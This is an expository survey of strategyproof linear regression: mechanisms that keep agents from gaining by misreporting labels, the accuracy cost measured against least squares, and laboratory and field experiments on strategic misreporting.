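1. Before the lie, the kth smallest residual in this group was zero, so at least k members had labels at or below their predictions.
2. Suppose none of these members lied. Their reports are the same as before and their predictions are higher, so all of their residuals are now negative.
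3. The kth smallest residual in the group would then be negative, but the rule makes it zero. At least one of these members must therefore have lied.
4. That liar's true label was at or below the old prediction, and the new prediction is higher still. The liar is worse off.

If the predictions all fall, the same argument applies with the directions reversed. As with least absolute deviations, any lies that change the formula leave at least one liar with a worse prediction. This proof takes a few lines and covers any number of features, whereas the flawed 2004 proof was long and geometric and covered only one feature.

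The lemma also shows that no two formulas can meet the requirements for the same reports. If two did, the second would give higher predictions for every member of one group, making that group's kth smallest residual negative.

Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to show that such a formula always exists. In the example with six points, there are nine ways to choose k and k′, and also nine ways to pick one point from each group. Each pick determines one line. A line that passes through a points on the left and b points on the right comes from ab of the nine picks, and it meets the requirements for ab of the nine choices of k and k′. For example, y = 2x − 3 passes through (2, 1) on the left and both (4, 5) and (6, 9) on the right. It comes from two picks and meets the requirements for two choices, the smallest residual on the left with either the middle or the largest on the right.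 The picks add up to nine over all lines, so the choices these lines satisfy, counted with repeats, also add up to nine. Since no choice of k and k′ can have two lines, each has exactly one.

### Finding the groups and the formula

The designer needs d separated groups and wants them to be large, because the rule ignores everyone outside them. With one feature, the designer can divide the agents in half. For more features, Chen and colleagues left open whether the designer can always find groups that each contain a fixed share of the agents.

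Two results from geometry together give a positive answer if the features are in *general position*, which for two features means that no three agents are on one line. The first is the same-type lemma, which Imre Bárány and Pavel Valtr proved in 1998. As stated in *A survey of mass partitions* (2020), it guarantees that any finite set of points has d disjoint subsets, each with at least a fixed share of the points, in which every choice of one point per subset has the same orientation. With two features, this means that a walk from a point in the first subset to one in the second and then to one in the third always turns left, or always turns right. *New bounds for the same-type lemma* (Bukh and Vasileuski, 2023) shows that a flat cut can't pass through the areas of all the subsets if they have this property, so the subsets are well separated.

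The general lemma guarantees only an extremely small share of the agents per group, but with two features a direct construction puts about a sixth of the agents in each group. By a classical theorem, three lines through a common point can divide a set of points into six sectors with about equal numbers. The designer takes every other sector as a group. A line that misses the common point crosses each of the three lines at most once, so it passes through at most four consecutive sectors, at most two of which are groups. A line through the common point passes through two opposite sectors, only one of which is a group.

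General position matters because a line meets every group that has a member on it. If all but two of a thousand agents have features on one line across the map, at least one of the three groups must contain only one or both of the remaining agents.

Finding the formula can also take a lot of computation. The designer can try every way of picking one member from each group, but five groups of a hundred allow ten billion picks. For ham sandwich cuts in general, *Computational Complexity of the α-Ham-Sandwich Problem* reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for halving cuts or for Steiger and Zhao's version when the number of dimensions is not fixed. *From Ham-Sandwich to Centerpoints* (2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a cut with prescribed shares exists and, if so, describes all such cuts, even when there are more sets than dimensions. By comparison, least absolute deviations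 requires only solving a linear program.

### The condition for any regression rule

Chen and colleagues also characterized strategyproof regression rules one agent at a time. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each agent's own prediction has the form

ŷᵢ = med(yᵢ, lᵢ, hᵢ),

where the influence bounds lᵢ and hᵢ may depend on the features and on everyone else's reports, but not on yᵢ. This is the condition for a single agent, applied to the prediction at that agent's features. For the agent at 5 in the resistant line example, the bounds are 6.25 and 7.5.

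The analyst can compute the bounds for rules whose fit always passes through d of the reports, as generalized resistant hyperplanes do. For a line, the analyst draws every line through two of the other agents' points and finds its height at the agent's feature. The analyst then runs the rule twice, once with the agent's report below all of these heights and once with it above them. The agent's predictions in the two runs are the lower and upper bounds, but if a prediction equals the agent's report, there is no bound on that side.

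The condition restricts only how an agent's report affects their own prediction. It does not directly limit how that report affects other agents' predictions, which allows strategyproof rules that behave very differently from a median.

### Impartial rules

A regression rule is *impartial* if no agent's prediction depends on their own report, in which case the two bounds are equal. Every impartial rule is strategyproof because lying doesn't change the liar's prediction. The simplest example swaps two agents' reports, so each agent's prediction is the other's report. Neither agent can gain by lying alone, but both gain if each reports the other's label.

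An impartial rule can also be discontinuous. Suppose the two agents have features 0 and 1. As under the swap rule, the prediction at 0 is the second agent's report, but the prediction at 1 is 0 if the first agent reports less than 5, and 10 otherwise. If the second agent reports 6 and the first agent's report rises from 4.9 to 5, the line jumps from y = 6 − 6x to y = 6 + 4x, while the first agent's own prediction stays at 6. Neither agent's report affects their own prediction, so each prediction is continuous in that agent's own report, as the condition requires. When a rule chooses a single number, strategyproofness does make it continuous in all the reports together.

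With more agents than coefficients, it is less obvious that there are impartial rules other than constant ones, because the predictions of any d agents with independent features already determine everyone else's. Chen and colleagues found a large family of them. For one feature, the prediction at x is

c + Σⱼ gⱼ(yⱼ)(x − xⱼ),

where c is a constant and each gⱼ can be any function of agent j's report. Each report tilts the line around the agent's own feature, and the agent's term is zero there. Chen and colleagues proved that, if all agents have different features, every impartial rule for fitting a line has this form.

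For example, suppose three agents have features 0, 1 and 2. Let c be 5, and let gⱼ be 1 if agent j reports more than 5 and 0 otherwise. If the reports are 8, 2 and 9, the first and third agents tilt the line, which becomes y = 3 + 2x and predicts 3, 5 and 7. If the agent at 1 reports 6 instead of 2, the line becomes y = 2 + 3x. The prediction for that agent is still 5, but the prediction for the agent at 2 rises from 7 to 8, closer to their label of 9. One agent gains and the other loses nothing, so the two form a successful coalition in the strong sense.

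The same trick works against every non-constant impartial rule for fitting a line, because an agent can change their report to help someone else without making themselves worse off. These rules are also poor estimators. If the labels come from a true line plus random noise, no impartial rule gives an unbiased estimate of that line.

### Why there is no formula for all of them

Moulin's phantom formula rests on the same condition for each agent, but its derivation also needs all agents to share one outcome. When they do, raising a report that is already above the outcome to the top of the scale leaves the outcome unchanged for everyone. In regression, the same move is guaranteed to leave only that agent's own prediction unchanged. Under the swap rule, it changes the other agent's prediction by the full amount of the move.

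Any two predictions lie on a line, so when fitting a line to two agents' reports, the designer can let each agent's lower and upper bounds be arbitrary functions of the other agent's report, provided that the lower bound never exceeds the upper. Every such choice gives a strategyproof rule, so a short list of phantoms cannot describe them all.

A third agent adds a constraint. If the features are 0, 1 and 2, the prediction in the middle must be the average of the other two, so the bounds must satisfy

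med(y₂, l₂, h₂) = ½ [med(y₁, l₁, h₁) + med(y₃, l₃, h₃)]

for all reports. Each pair of bounds depends on the other two agents' reports, so the unknowns are six functions of two variables each, and every further agent adds another equation. Chen and colleagues wrote that they could not solve the equations "despite significant effort", except for impartial rules, where the upper and lower bounds coincide.

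They suggested that phantom points might help, as phantoms do for a single number. Adding fixed points to the data before applying any of their rules keeps the rule group strategyproof, but they did not know whether any number of added points would be enough to cover every strategyproof rule, or how many it would take. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues still listed a complete characterization as an open question.

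## The accuracy lost to honesty in regression, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, researchers knew several families of strategyproof regression rules but had little idea how close such a rule could come to least squares. Chen and colleagues measured this with the approximation ratio for squared errors. They proved that for some sets of features no strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. The lowest ratio they could guarantee with a strategyproof rule was n, the number of agents.

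In September 2026, Huang and colleagues showed that the best ratio a deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee for every set of features is d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients, including the intercept. For a line, the ratio is 3 regardless of the number of agents. The 2018 paper leaves the intercept out of d, so in its notation the ratio would be d + 2.

### The bounds of 2018

The upper bound of n comes from least absolute deviations. Write eᵢ for agent i's error under that rule and rᵢ for their error under least squares, where an error is the label minus the prediction. Then

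Σeᵢ² ≤ (Σ|eᵢ|)² ≤ (Σ|rᵢ|)² ≤ n Σrᵢ².

The left inequality holds because squaring a sum of positive numbers gives all their squares plus cross terms. The middle one holds because least absolute deviations minimizes total absolute error. The right one is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of n numbers is at most n times the sum of their squares.

The true ratio of least absolute deviations does grow in proportion to n, as Hossain and Shah note. Suppose a water board gives each farm an allowance in proportion to its area, so the formula has one coefficient and no intercept. Ten farms of 1 hectare need no water, and one farm of 9 hectares needs 9 units. Raising the allowance from zero to one unit per hectare adds 10 to the total absolute error of the small farms and takes 9 off that of the large one, so least absolute deviations sets the allowance at zero. The sum of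 squared errors is then 81. Least squares sets the allowance at about 0.89 units per hectare, for a sum of 8.9, so the ratio is 9.1. With 101 small farms and one of 100 hectares needing 100 units, the ratio is about 100. Chen and colleagues remark that none of the other strategyproof rules they studied keeps its ratio bounded as the number of agents grows.

Their lower bound of 2 uses the influence bounds. Suppose the designer fits a line to four agents with features 1, 2, 3 and about 3.15, where the first three have label 0 and the fourth has label Y. The fourth feature's value makes the least-squares line predict exactly Y/2 for that agent, which gives a sum of squared errors of Y²/2. Any line through the fourth agent's point has a sum of at least Y².

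While the other reports stay fixed, a strategyproof rule gives the fourth agent the prediction med(Y, l, h), where l and h don't depend on Y. There are two cases:

- If h is above 0, some positive Y lies between the two bounds. The line then passes through the fourth agent's point, and the sum is at least Y², which is twice the optimum.
- If h is 0 or less, let Y be 1. The prediction is at most 0, so the fourth agent's squared error alone is at least 1. The optimum is ½.

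The same construction works for any larger number of agents, but not for three. With three agents at different features, least absolute deviations gives the line through the outer two points, and its ratio is always below 2. For equally spaced features, the ratio is 1.5.

### Leverage

In the water example, least absolute deviations counts a one-unit error at the large farm the same as one at a small farm. But the large farm's allowance depends much more on the coefficient. Statisticians measure this dependence by an agent's *leverage*, which is how much the agent's least-squares prediction rises when their own label rises by 1. Leverages depend only on the features, lie between 0 and 1, and add up to d.

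For a constant, every agent has leverage 1/n. For a line, agent i's leverage is

λᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average feature. The four shops that have been open for 0, 1, 2 and 3 years have leverages of 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. This is why the newest shop could raise its least-squares allocation from 2 to 3.4 crates by adding 2 to its report. In the 2018 lower bound, the fourth agent has leverage ½.

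Leverage also limits how far one prediction can move if the others hardly change. If the formula changes and the predictions move by u₁, u₂ and so on, then

uᵢ² ≤ λᵢ Σuⱼ².

To see why, let mᵢⱼ be how much agent i's least-squares prediction rises when agent j's label rises by 1, so that mᵢᵢ = λᵢ. Least squares reproduces any set of labels that the formula can fit perfectly, so uᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼuⱼ. Since Σⱼ mᵢⱼ² = λᵢ, the result follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

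Huang and colleagues use the rule that minimizes

Σ √λᵢ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

and breaks ties by a fixed strictly convex criterion. It is group strategyproof because the weights depend only on public features. In the water example, the large farm's weight is nine times that of a small farm. Raising the allowance by one unit per hectare now adds 10 to the weighted total and takes off 81, so the rule allows one unit per hectare. The sum of squared errors is 10, and the ratio falls from 9.1 to 1.12. When the formula is a constant, all weights are equal and the rule is the median.

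### Why the ratio is at most d + 1

The proof compares the weighted rule with least squares. For agent i, let eᵢ be the error under the weighted rule, rᵢ the error under least squares, and uᵢ = rᵢ − eᵢ the difference between the two predictions. Let E², R² and U² be the sums of the squares of eᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ, and let A = Σ√λᵢ|eᵢ| be the total weighted error. The aim is to show that E² is at most (d + 1)R².

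1. A ≤ Σ√λᵢ|rᵢ|, because the rule minimizes the total weighted error.
2. Σ√λᵢ|rᵢ| ≤ √d·R, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the squares of the weights add up to d. So A ≤ √d·R.
3. |uᵢ| ≤ √λᵢ·U, by the limit on how far one prediction can move. Multiplying by |eᵢ| and adding up over all agents gives Σ|eᵢuᵢ| ≤ A·U.
4. R² = Σ(eᵢ + uᵢ)² = E² + 2Σeᵢuᵢ + U². With step 3, this gives E² ≤ R² + 2AU − U².
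5. 2AU − U² ≤ A², because (A − U)² can't be negative. So E² ≤ R² + A² ≤ (d + 1)R².

The 2018 bound contains n because every agent has a weight of 1, so the squared weights of the n agents sum to n, whereas squared leverage weights sum to d.

The five steps still hold if the designer permits only some linear formulas. If the designer permits only those without negative coefficients, for example, R² is the sum for the best permitted formula, and the ratio is still at most d + 1. The class of permitted formulas has to be convex only to make the rule strategyproof. Huang and colleagues report that they proposed the weights, and that ChatGPT derived the guarantee of d + 1 and then extended it to all convex classes.

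The rule can do as badly as its guarantee allows. Suppose two agents with features 0 and 2 have the label 0, and four agents with feature 1 have the label 1. The lines y = 0 and y = 1 tie for the smallest total weighted error, about 1.63. If the tie-break favors small coefficients, the rule returns y = 0, and the sum of squared errors is 4. The least-squares line is y = 2/3, with a sum of 4/3, so the ratio is 3. A different tie-break would help with these labels, but every strategyproof rule has a ratio of at least 3 for some labels.

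### Why d + 1 is also the limit

Huang and colleagues prove the lower bound for deterministic rules and also for any lottery that is strategyproof in expectation when each agent's loss is their squared error. This includes universally strategyproof lotteries, because every rule that such a lottery might draw is strategyproof no matter how strongly agents dislike large errors.

The proof uses d + 1 agents whose features force their predictions to add up to zero, whatever the formula. For example, with one coefficient and a formula through the origin, the two agents could have features 1 and −1. If the labels add up to s, so do the errors. Least squares gives every agent the same error, s/(d + 1), so the optimal sum of squares is s²/(d + 1).

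Suppose the labels add up to zero. Some formula fits them perfectly, so a rule with a finite ratio must do so too, and all errors are zero. Now suppose one agent's true label rises slowly and the agent always reports it truthfully. The agent's expected squared error changes because the label moves relative to the prediction and because the new report changes the prediction. But a truthful report is already the agent's best choice, so a tiny change in the report has no first-order effect on the agent's expected squared error. As the label rises, the expected squared error therefore grows at a rate equal to twice the agent's expected error.

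Summing these rates over all agents gives the growth rate of the total expected squared error. When the labels sum to s, the errors also sum to s, so this rate is 2s. When the labels sum to τ, the total expected squared error is therefore τ², which is d + 1 times the optimum.

This addition takes some care because raising one agent's label leads to different labels from raising another's. Huang and colleagues handle this by averaging over a very large region of labels with the same sum. The regions reached by raising different agents' labels then differ only by small shifts, whose effect vanishes as the region grows.

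The result also covers ordinary formulas with an intercept. The designer places d agents at the corners of a triangle when d = 3, or of the equivalent shape for other values of d, and replaces the last agent with d² agents at the center. For a line, where d = 2, this puts two agents at the ends and four in the middle, as in the example with a ratio of 3.

Another rule reaches the same ratio by random sampling. Dereziński and Warmuth (2017), in *Unbiased estimates for linear regression via volume sampling*, considered an analyst who knows all the features but can obtain only d labels. The analyst draws d points at random, obtains their labels and fits the formula to them exactly. For a line, the chance of drawing a pair of points is proportional to the squared distance between their features. If the features are in general position, the expected sum of squared errors over all the points is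 exactly d + 1 times the optimum. Dereziński and Warmuth state that no method limited to d labels can guarantee less, and that choosing the points deterministically can increase the error by a factor of n.

Their method is also a universally strategyproof mechanism. The agents the analyst draws get exactly the predictions they report, and the other agents have no influence. When there is one coefficient and all agents have the same feature value, the method is random dictatorship.

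### Drawing half as many agents

If agents care only about their expected absolute error, a lottery can come much closer to least squares. Huang and colleagues draw about d/2 agents and fit their reports exactly, which leaves about half of the coefficients free, and then choose those by least squares. They call this method *partial interpolation*.

For a line, the rule draws one agent at random, each with probability equal to half their leverage, and returns the least-squares line among those that pass through that agent's report. In the shop example, the true needs are 4, 0, 0 and 4 crates. The table shows the newest shop's error when its manager reports the truth and when the manager reports 6.

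| Shop drawn | Probability | Error if truthful | Error after reporting 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open 0 years (newest) | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |
| Open 1 year | 0.15 | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Open 2 years | 0.15 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Open 3 years | 0.35 | 2.57 | 1.29 |
| Expected error | | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The false report helps whenever the rule draws another shop, which reduces the error by 0.7 on average. But with probability 0.35 the rule draws the newest shop, and the false report then moves the line 2 crates away from the true need, which adds 0.7 to the average error.

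The two effects balance in general, not just for these numbers. Suppose the rule draws one agent at a time, each with a probability proportional to their current leverage. At the first draw the leverages add up to d, so the chance of drawing agent i is λᵢ/d. If the rule draws agent j, the fit must pass through j's report, and agent i's leverage falls to

λᵢ − mᵢⱼ²/λⱼ.

Averaged over all the agents j whom the rule might draw, with probabilities λⱼ/d, this is λᵢ minus Σmᵢⱼ²/d. The squares add up to λᵢ, so each agent keeps a share 1 − 1/d of their leverage on average. The remaining leverages add up to d − 1, and the next draw works in the same way with d − 1 in place of d. Working through all b draws gives two results:

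- The chance that the rule draws agent i is (b/d)λᵢ.
- The leverage that agent i keeps, counted as zero if the rule draws them, is on average (1 − b/d)λᵢ.

A lie of size δ costs the agent δ if the rule draws them. Otherwise it brings the prediction closer by at most δ times the leverage they have left. The expected cost of the lie is therefore at least

(b/d)λᵢδ − (1 − b/d)λᵢδ = (2b/d − 1)λᵢδ,

which is never negative if b is at least d/2. The designer wants b to be as small as possible, because every draw makes the fit worse. If d is odd, the rule tosses a coin between the whole numbers just below and just above d/2. With a single constant, this is Feldman and Wilf's lottery, which has a ratio of 3/2.

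The same step-by-step reasoning gives the accuracy. Making the fit pass through agent i's report moves that prediction by the agent's current error, eᵢ. By the limit on how far one prediction can move, this adds eᵢ²/λᵢ to the sum of squares if the rest of the formula adjusts in the best way. The chance of drawing agent i is λᵢ/d, so the leverage cancels, and the expected increase is at most Σeᵢ²/d. The first draw therefore multiplies the expected sum by at most (d + 1)/d, the next by at most d/(d − 1), and so on. After b draws, the expected sum is at most

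(d + 1)/(d + 1 − b)

times the optimum. Drawing all d agents gives d + 1, as in Dereziński and Warmuth's method. In the shop example, one draw multiplies the sum by 3/2, from 16 to 24. With b at or around d/2, the ratio is

2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1),

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up.

| Coefficients (d) | Formula | Agents drawn | Ratio in expectation, absolute error | Best deterministic ratio, d + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
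| 1 | Constant | 0 or 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | Line | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Two features and an intercept | 1 or 2 | 1.67 | 4 |
| 10 | Nine features and an intercept | 5 | 1.83 | 11 |

However many coefficients the formula has, the ratio in expectation stays below 2.

Huang and colleagues prove that no lottery of this kind guarantees a lower ratio. For d = 2, they use three agents whose predictions add up to zero. If the labels add up to t, so do the errors. Partial interpolation fits one agent exactly and gives the other two an error of t/2 each. The sum of squared errors is then t²/2, which is 1.5 times the optimum of t²/3. For a rule to have a ratio below 1.5, on average more than two of the three labels would have to be above their predictions.

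Honesty limits how widely a rule can spread the errors. If an agent's label is above the prediction with probability p, the agent's expected absolute error must grow at a rate of at least 2p − 1 as the label rises. Otherwise, the agent would have a reason to exaggerate when the label is lower. If the three probabilities add up to more than 2, the three rates add up to more than 1, so the total absolute error grows faster than t. Huang and colleagues show that the ratio of this error to t would then increase without limit, so the rule couldn't be accurate. Negative errors make this worse, because the positive ones must then add up to more than t.

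### How much agents dislike large errors

Partial interpolation relies on the agents' displeasure being proportional to their error. If the newest shop's manager cares about the squared error instead, reporting 6 lowers the expected squared error from 6.65 to 5.06, so the lottery is no longer strategyproof.

No lottery can avoid the loss in that case, because the lower bound of d + 1 applies to these agents. Huang and colleagues considered agents whose displeasure is the error raised to a power p, where p is 1 for absolute error and 2 for squared error. They found that lotteries can reduce the loss for every positive p except 2.

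For p of 1 or more, their lottery independently draws two groups of d agents, fits a formula exactly to each group, and usually returns the midpoint of the two formulas. Averaging two independent fits halves the expected error that sampling adds to the optimum, so always returning the midpoint would give a ratio of 1 + d/2.

However, an agent in only one of the groups could manipulate the midpoint. Suppose the agent's label is 10 and the other group's formula predicts 0 for them. The midpoint is 5, and reporting 20 would raise it to 10. The lottery therefore sometimes returns a formula on the line through the two fits, but beyond one of them. With a truthful report, these formulas predict about 12.1 and −2.1 for the agent. If the agent exaggerates, the midpoint moves closer to 10, but the other two predictions move further away.

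The more agents dislike large errors, the more the outcome at −2.1 deters them, so the lottery needs these extreme formulas less often for high powers. For p = 4 it returns the midpoint three quarters of the time and each extreme formula one eighth of the time. For powers close to 1, agents are relatively more sensitive to small errors, and most of the deterrence comes from the outcome at 12.1. The lottery needs the extremes most often at p = 2, where it returns the midpoint half the time.

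At p = 2, honesty eliminates the gain from averaging. Let T be the random weight on the fit that the agent can't influence and 1 − T the weight on the other fit. To first order, a small exaggeration changes the agent's expected squared error in proportion to the average of T(1 − T), so honesty requires this average to be zero. The lottery multiplies the sampling error by the average of (1 − T)² + T², which equals 1 minus twice the average of T(1 − T). Honesty therefore makes this factor 1, the same as for a single group.

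For powers below 1, the lottery returns either one of the two fits or their midpoint, because agents who care a lot about small errors don't want to lose a perfect fit. The table shows the ratios for a line.

| Power p | Guaranteed ratio for a line | Best possible? |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2.59 | Not known |
| 1 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.00 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.83 | Not known |
| 4 | 2.50 | Not known |

The ratios of these lotteries grow in proportion to d, so only the result for absolute error has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of coefficients. The designer must also know p, which must be the same for all agents. The rule with leverage weights doesn't require the designer to know p, because it is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences.

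### Typical data

The ratio d + 1 describes the worst possible labels. With ten coefficients, it allows a sum of squared errors 11 times the optimum, but ordinary data lead to much smaller losses. *Robustness in sparse linear models* (2015) gives the efficiency of least absolute deviations relative to least squares as about 2/π when errors are normally distributed and there are few coefficients. The estimated coefficients therefore have about 1.57 times as much variance as under least squares, the same factor that Caragiannis and colleagues give for the median compared with the mean.

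The effect on the sum of squared errors is even smaller. With a thousand agents and ten coefficients, the least-squares sum is about 990 times the noise variance. Least absolute deviations adds about 5.7 times that variance, so its sum is about 1.006 times as large.

If the noise is equally large for every agent, weighting the absolute errors by leverage makes the estimates less precise in large samples, unless the leverages are all equal. The weights protect against cases like the water example, in which a few agents have extreme features and labels that don't fit the rest of the data. A designer can check the leverages before collecting any labels, and if none is much larger than the others, the weighted and unweighted rules will usually give similar results.

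The ratio also measures how well a formula fits the labels, even when a true formula lies behind them. If the errors follow a double-exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal one, least absolute deviations estimates the true coefficients more precisely than least squares. The ratio for least absolute deviations is still at least 1, because least squares minimizes the squared error on the reported labels.

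Chen and colleagues suggested studying labels drawn from a probability distribution. Caragiannis and colleagues had already done this for fitting a single constant, by searching among all the generalized medians. Regression has no comparable list of strategyproof rules to search, and the question still appears to be open there.

### Restricted and nonlinear models

The results for lotteries assume that every linear formula is allowed, but many designers restrict the coefficients, for example to be nonnegative or to stay below some limit. The rule with leverage weights still works if the restricted class is convex. Partial interpolation may not, because it has to fit the drawn agents' reports exactly and perhaps no permitted formula does. For example, if predictions can't fall as a feature rises, no permitted formula fits two agents when the one with the higher feature reports the lower label.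 Choosing the nearest permitted formula gives these agents some influence over a prediction that no longer matches their report, so the argument that they lose by lying fails. Huang and colleagues list lotteries for convex and bounded classes as an open problem.

They also suggest adding outside advice, which Balkanski and Zhu have so far studied for constants and lines through the origin, using absolute rather than squared errors.

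The ratio is at most 4 for nonlinear curves that are linear in their coefficients, such as a + bx + cx², because the designer can treat x² as a second feature. Neural networks are not linear in their coefficients, and averaging the predictions of two networks generally gives a function that no network of the same size can produce. The class of functions is therefore not convex, so the proof that least absolute deviations, weighted or unweighted, is strategyproof does not apply.

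## What people do when the rule can be manipulated, studied since 2010

The guarantees for strategyproof rules assume that people tell the truth when lying can't help them, and the case against least squares assumes that they lie when it can. Economists have tested both assumptions in a few experiments. They have also worked out what outcome a manipulable rule produces if everyone exaggerates to their best advantage.

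### Requests from Zara's stores

Hossain and Shah motivate their work with the Spanish clothing chain Zara, an example they take from Dekel and colleagues. They write that Zara predicts demand at each store partly from figures the store reports. They also say that store managers may distort these figures to get more of the popular items, and that there is substantial evidence that this is widespread.

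Caro and Gallien (2007), who redesigned the process with Zara, are more cautious in *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network*. Before the redesign, each manager received a weekly list of the items in the warehouse and requested a quantity of each size. The list didn't show how much stock was left. A warehouse team then adjusted the requests, usually downwards, to fit the stock. Managers could request any quantity, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Combining Art With Science, Zara Competes With 'Fast Fashion'*.

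Managers can gain by exaggerating their requests under this kind of rationing. Suppose three stores need 20, 40 and 60 shirts, the warehouse has 60, and the team cuts all requests in the same proportion. Honest managers get 10, 20 and 30. If the second manager asks for 160, the requests add up to 240 and the team cuts each to a quarter, so that store gets the 40 it needs and the other two get 5 and 15. The warehouse could instead cap every delivery at the same number, a strategyproof rule that Yves Sprumont characterized in 1991. The cap here would be 20, and a manager who needs more couldn't raise it by asking for more.

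Caro and Gallien describe from direct knowledge the process and the managers' pay, which depended mainly on total sales, but they inferred the exaggeration. They write that they "believe" managers frequently asked for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected that a best-selling item was scarce. The requests went to the warehouse team and were not used in a forecast. Forecasts came with the new process, which combines some input from managers with past sales.

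The 2010 article *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* reports a controlled field experiment in which the new process raised sales by 3 to 4 percent. The estimated extra revenue was about $233 million for 2007 and $353 million for 2008. These gains don't measure what exaggeration had cost Zara, because the new process also changed how the company divided sizes among stores.

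### Least squares in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the true values and so can measure the lies. Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012), in *Strategic behavior in regressions*, recruited 96 students at the University of Valencia and put them in groups of eight for 48 rounds. Half of the groups used least squares, and the other half used a resistant line, the strategyproof rule that makes the median residual zero in both a left group and a right group of data points.

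In each round, the eight members of a group had publicly known incomes of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16. Each member also had a private "contribution", equal to their income plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. They reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and the rule fitted a line to the eight reports. A member earned 5 points minus the distance between their true contribution and the line's prediction for them, but never less than zero. Ten points were worth one euro. The random noise was the same under both rules.

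| | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of misreport | 2.79 | 1.32 |
| The same, for members with income 2 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| The same, for members with income 16 | 4.23 | 1.48 |
| Average fitted slope (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average fitted intercept (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Average points per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

Misreports under least squares averaged about 3.5 in the first rounds and later fell to between 2.5 and 3. Under the resistant line they stayed near 1.5. The resistant line's slope and intercept did not differ significantly from the true values, while least squares gave a line that was too flat. The limits on reports probably contributed to the flattening. A member with an income of 16 could understate their contribution by about 16 but overstate it by only about 8, while members with low incomes could overstate by more than they could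 understate.

With normally distributed noise of this size, members would have earned about 3.6 points a round by reporting honestly under least squares. Lying under least squares therefore lowered their earnings by about 0.7 points a round, twice the shortfall under the resistant line. It is less certain how much more money they earned under the resistant line. The points per round imply a difference of about 1.70 euros over the whole experiment, but the average payments that Perote and colleagues give, 17.03 and 17.36 euros, differ by only 0.33. The published version, *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2014), states in its abstract only that participants never earned less under the resistant line.

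Participants did not always tell the truth under the strategyproof rule. The left group had incomes of 2, 4 and 6 and the right group 12, 14 and 16, so the rule ignored the reports of the two members in between. Those two still misreported by 1.42 and 1.26 on average, though they had nothing to gain or lose by it. The other members could also exaggerate without effect, as long as their report stayed on the same side of the line. Misreports under the resistant line may therefore come from indifference or confusion as much as from attempts to manipulate, and many did no harm.

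The instructions for least squares may have encouraged lying because, unlike those for an ordinary survey, they included a worked example of how to gain from it. In the example, a member with an income of 16 and a contribution of 10 raises their payoff from 0.7 to 3.9 points by reporting 2.3.

### Votes on a budget

Other experiments compare the average with the median. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports that in earlier experiments on a single number, people cast extreme votes when the average decided the outcome, as theory predicts. In its own experiment, 120 participants in groups of five divided 100 units among three projects. Half of the groups used the average of the votes, and the others used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100.

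The scaling makes this version of the median manipulable. In one set of preferences, the five voters' ideal budgets were (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). If everyone votes honestly, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, and scaling them up to 100 gives (12.5, 12.5, 75). If the first voter instead reports (35, 35, 30), the medians are 10, 10 and 30, and scaling them up gives (20, 20, 60), that voter's ideal budget. The lie would have raised the voter's payoff from about 32 points to 200, or by 1.68 euros, as long as the others voted honestly. No participant found it, even in rounds where they knew everyone's ideal budget.

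Participants voted for the extremes under the average when the best strategy was easy to see. Of the 288 outcomes under each rule, none under the average matched what honest votes would have given, compared with 39 under the scaled median. In two of the four sets of preferences, one voter held the middle position on every project, and honest voting was an equilibrium under the scaled median. That voter mostly told the truth. The others often voted dishonestly in ways that did not change the result, as the members with middle incomes did in the regression experiment.

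The scaled median also gave participants a higher total payoff, and 77 percent of its outcomes were Pareto efficient, compared with 70 percent for the average. The difference in efficiency was significant only in rounds where participants knew each other's preferences.

People seem to exaggerate less outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, invited 510 students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to vote by e-mail. Each group of 17 divided 100 euros between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden, using either the average or the median of its votes. Puppe and Rollmann expected more extreme votes and higher turnout under the average, but found no significant difference in either. Strategic voting was much rarer than in laboratory experiments.

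The students had little at stake, since all the money went to the projects, and those who voted may have differed from those who didn't. In a questionnaire, only 12 percent of voters under the average rule and 18 percent under the median rule correctly judged how much their vote had changed the result.

### Where exaggeration ends

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports from which no agent can gain by changing only their own. Suppose a group takes the average of reports between 0 and 1, and the true values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Honest reports would average 0.4. In equilibrium the agents report 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. The first two agents would like a lower result but can't report less than 0, and the third would like a higher one but can't report more than 1.

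Sometimes one agent gets exactly what they want. If the true values are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and the agents report 0, 0.8 and 1, the average is 0.6, the middle agent's true value.

Renault and Trannoy proved in 2005 that the average has exactly one equilibrium outcome, and that it equals the outcome of the evenly spaced phantom rule when everyone is truthful. In the first example, the phantoms are 1/3 and 2/3, and the median of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/3. To see why the two always agree, let y be the equilibrium outcome. Everyone with a true value above y reports 1, everyone below reports 0, and agents exactly at y may report anything. The average of the reports, which is y, therefore satisfies

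share of agents above y ≤ y ≤ share of agents at or above y.

The shares fall as y rises, so only one value of y can meet this condition. That value is the highest y for which at least a share y of the agents are at or above y, which is the grading-curve definition of the evenly spaced phantom rule.

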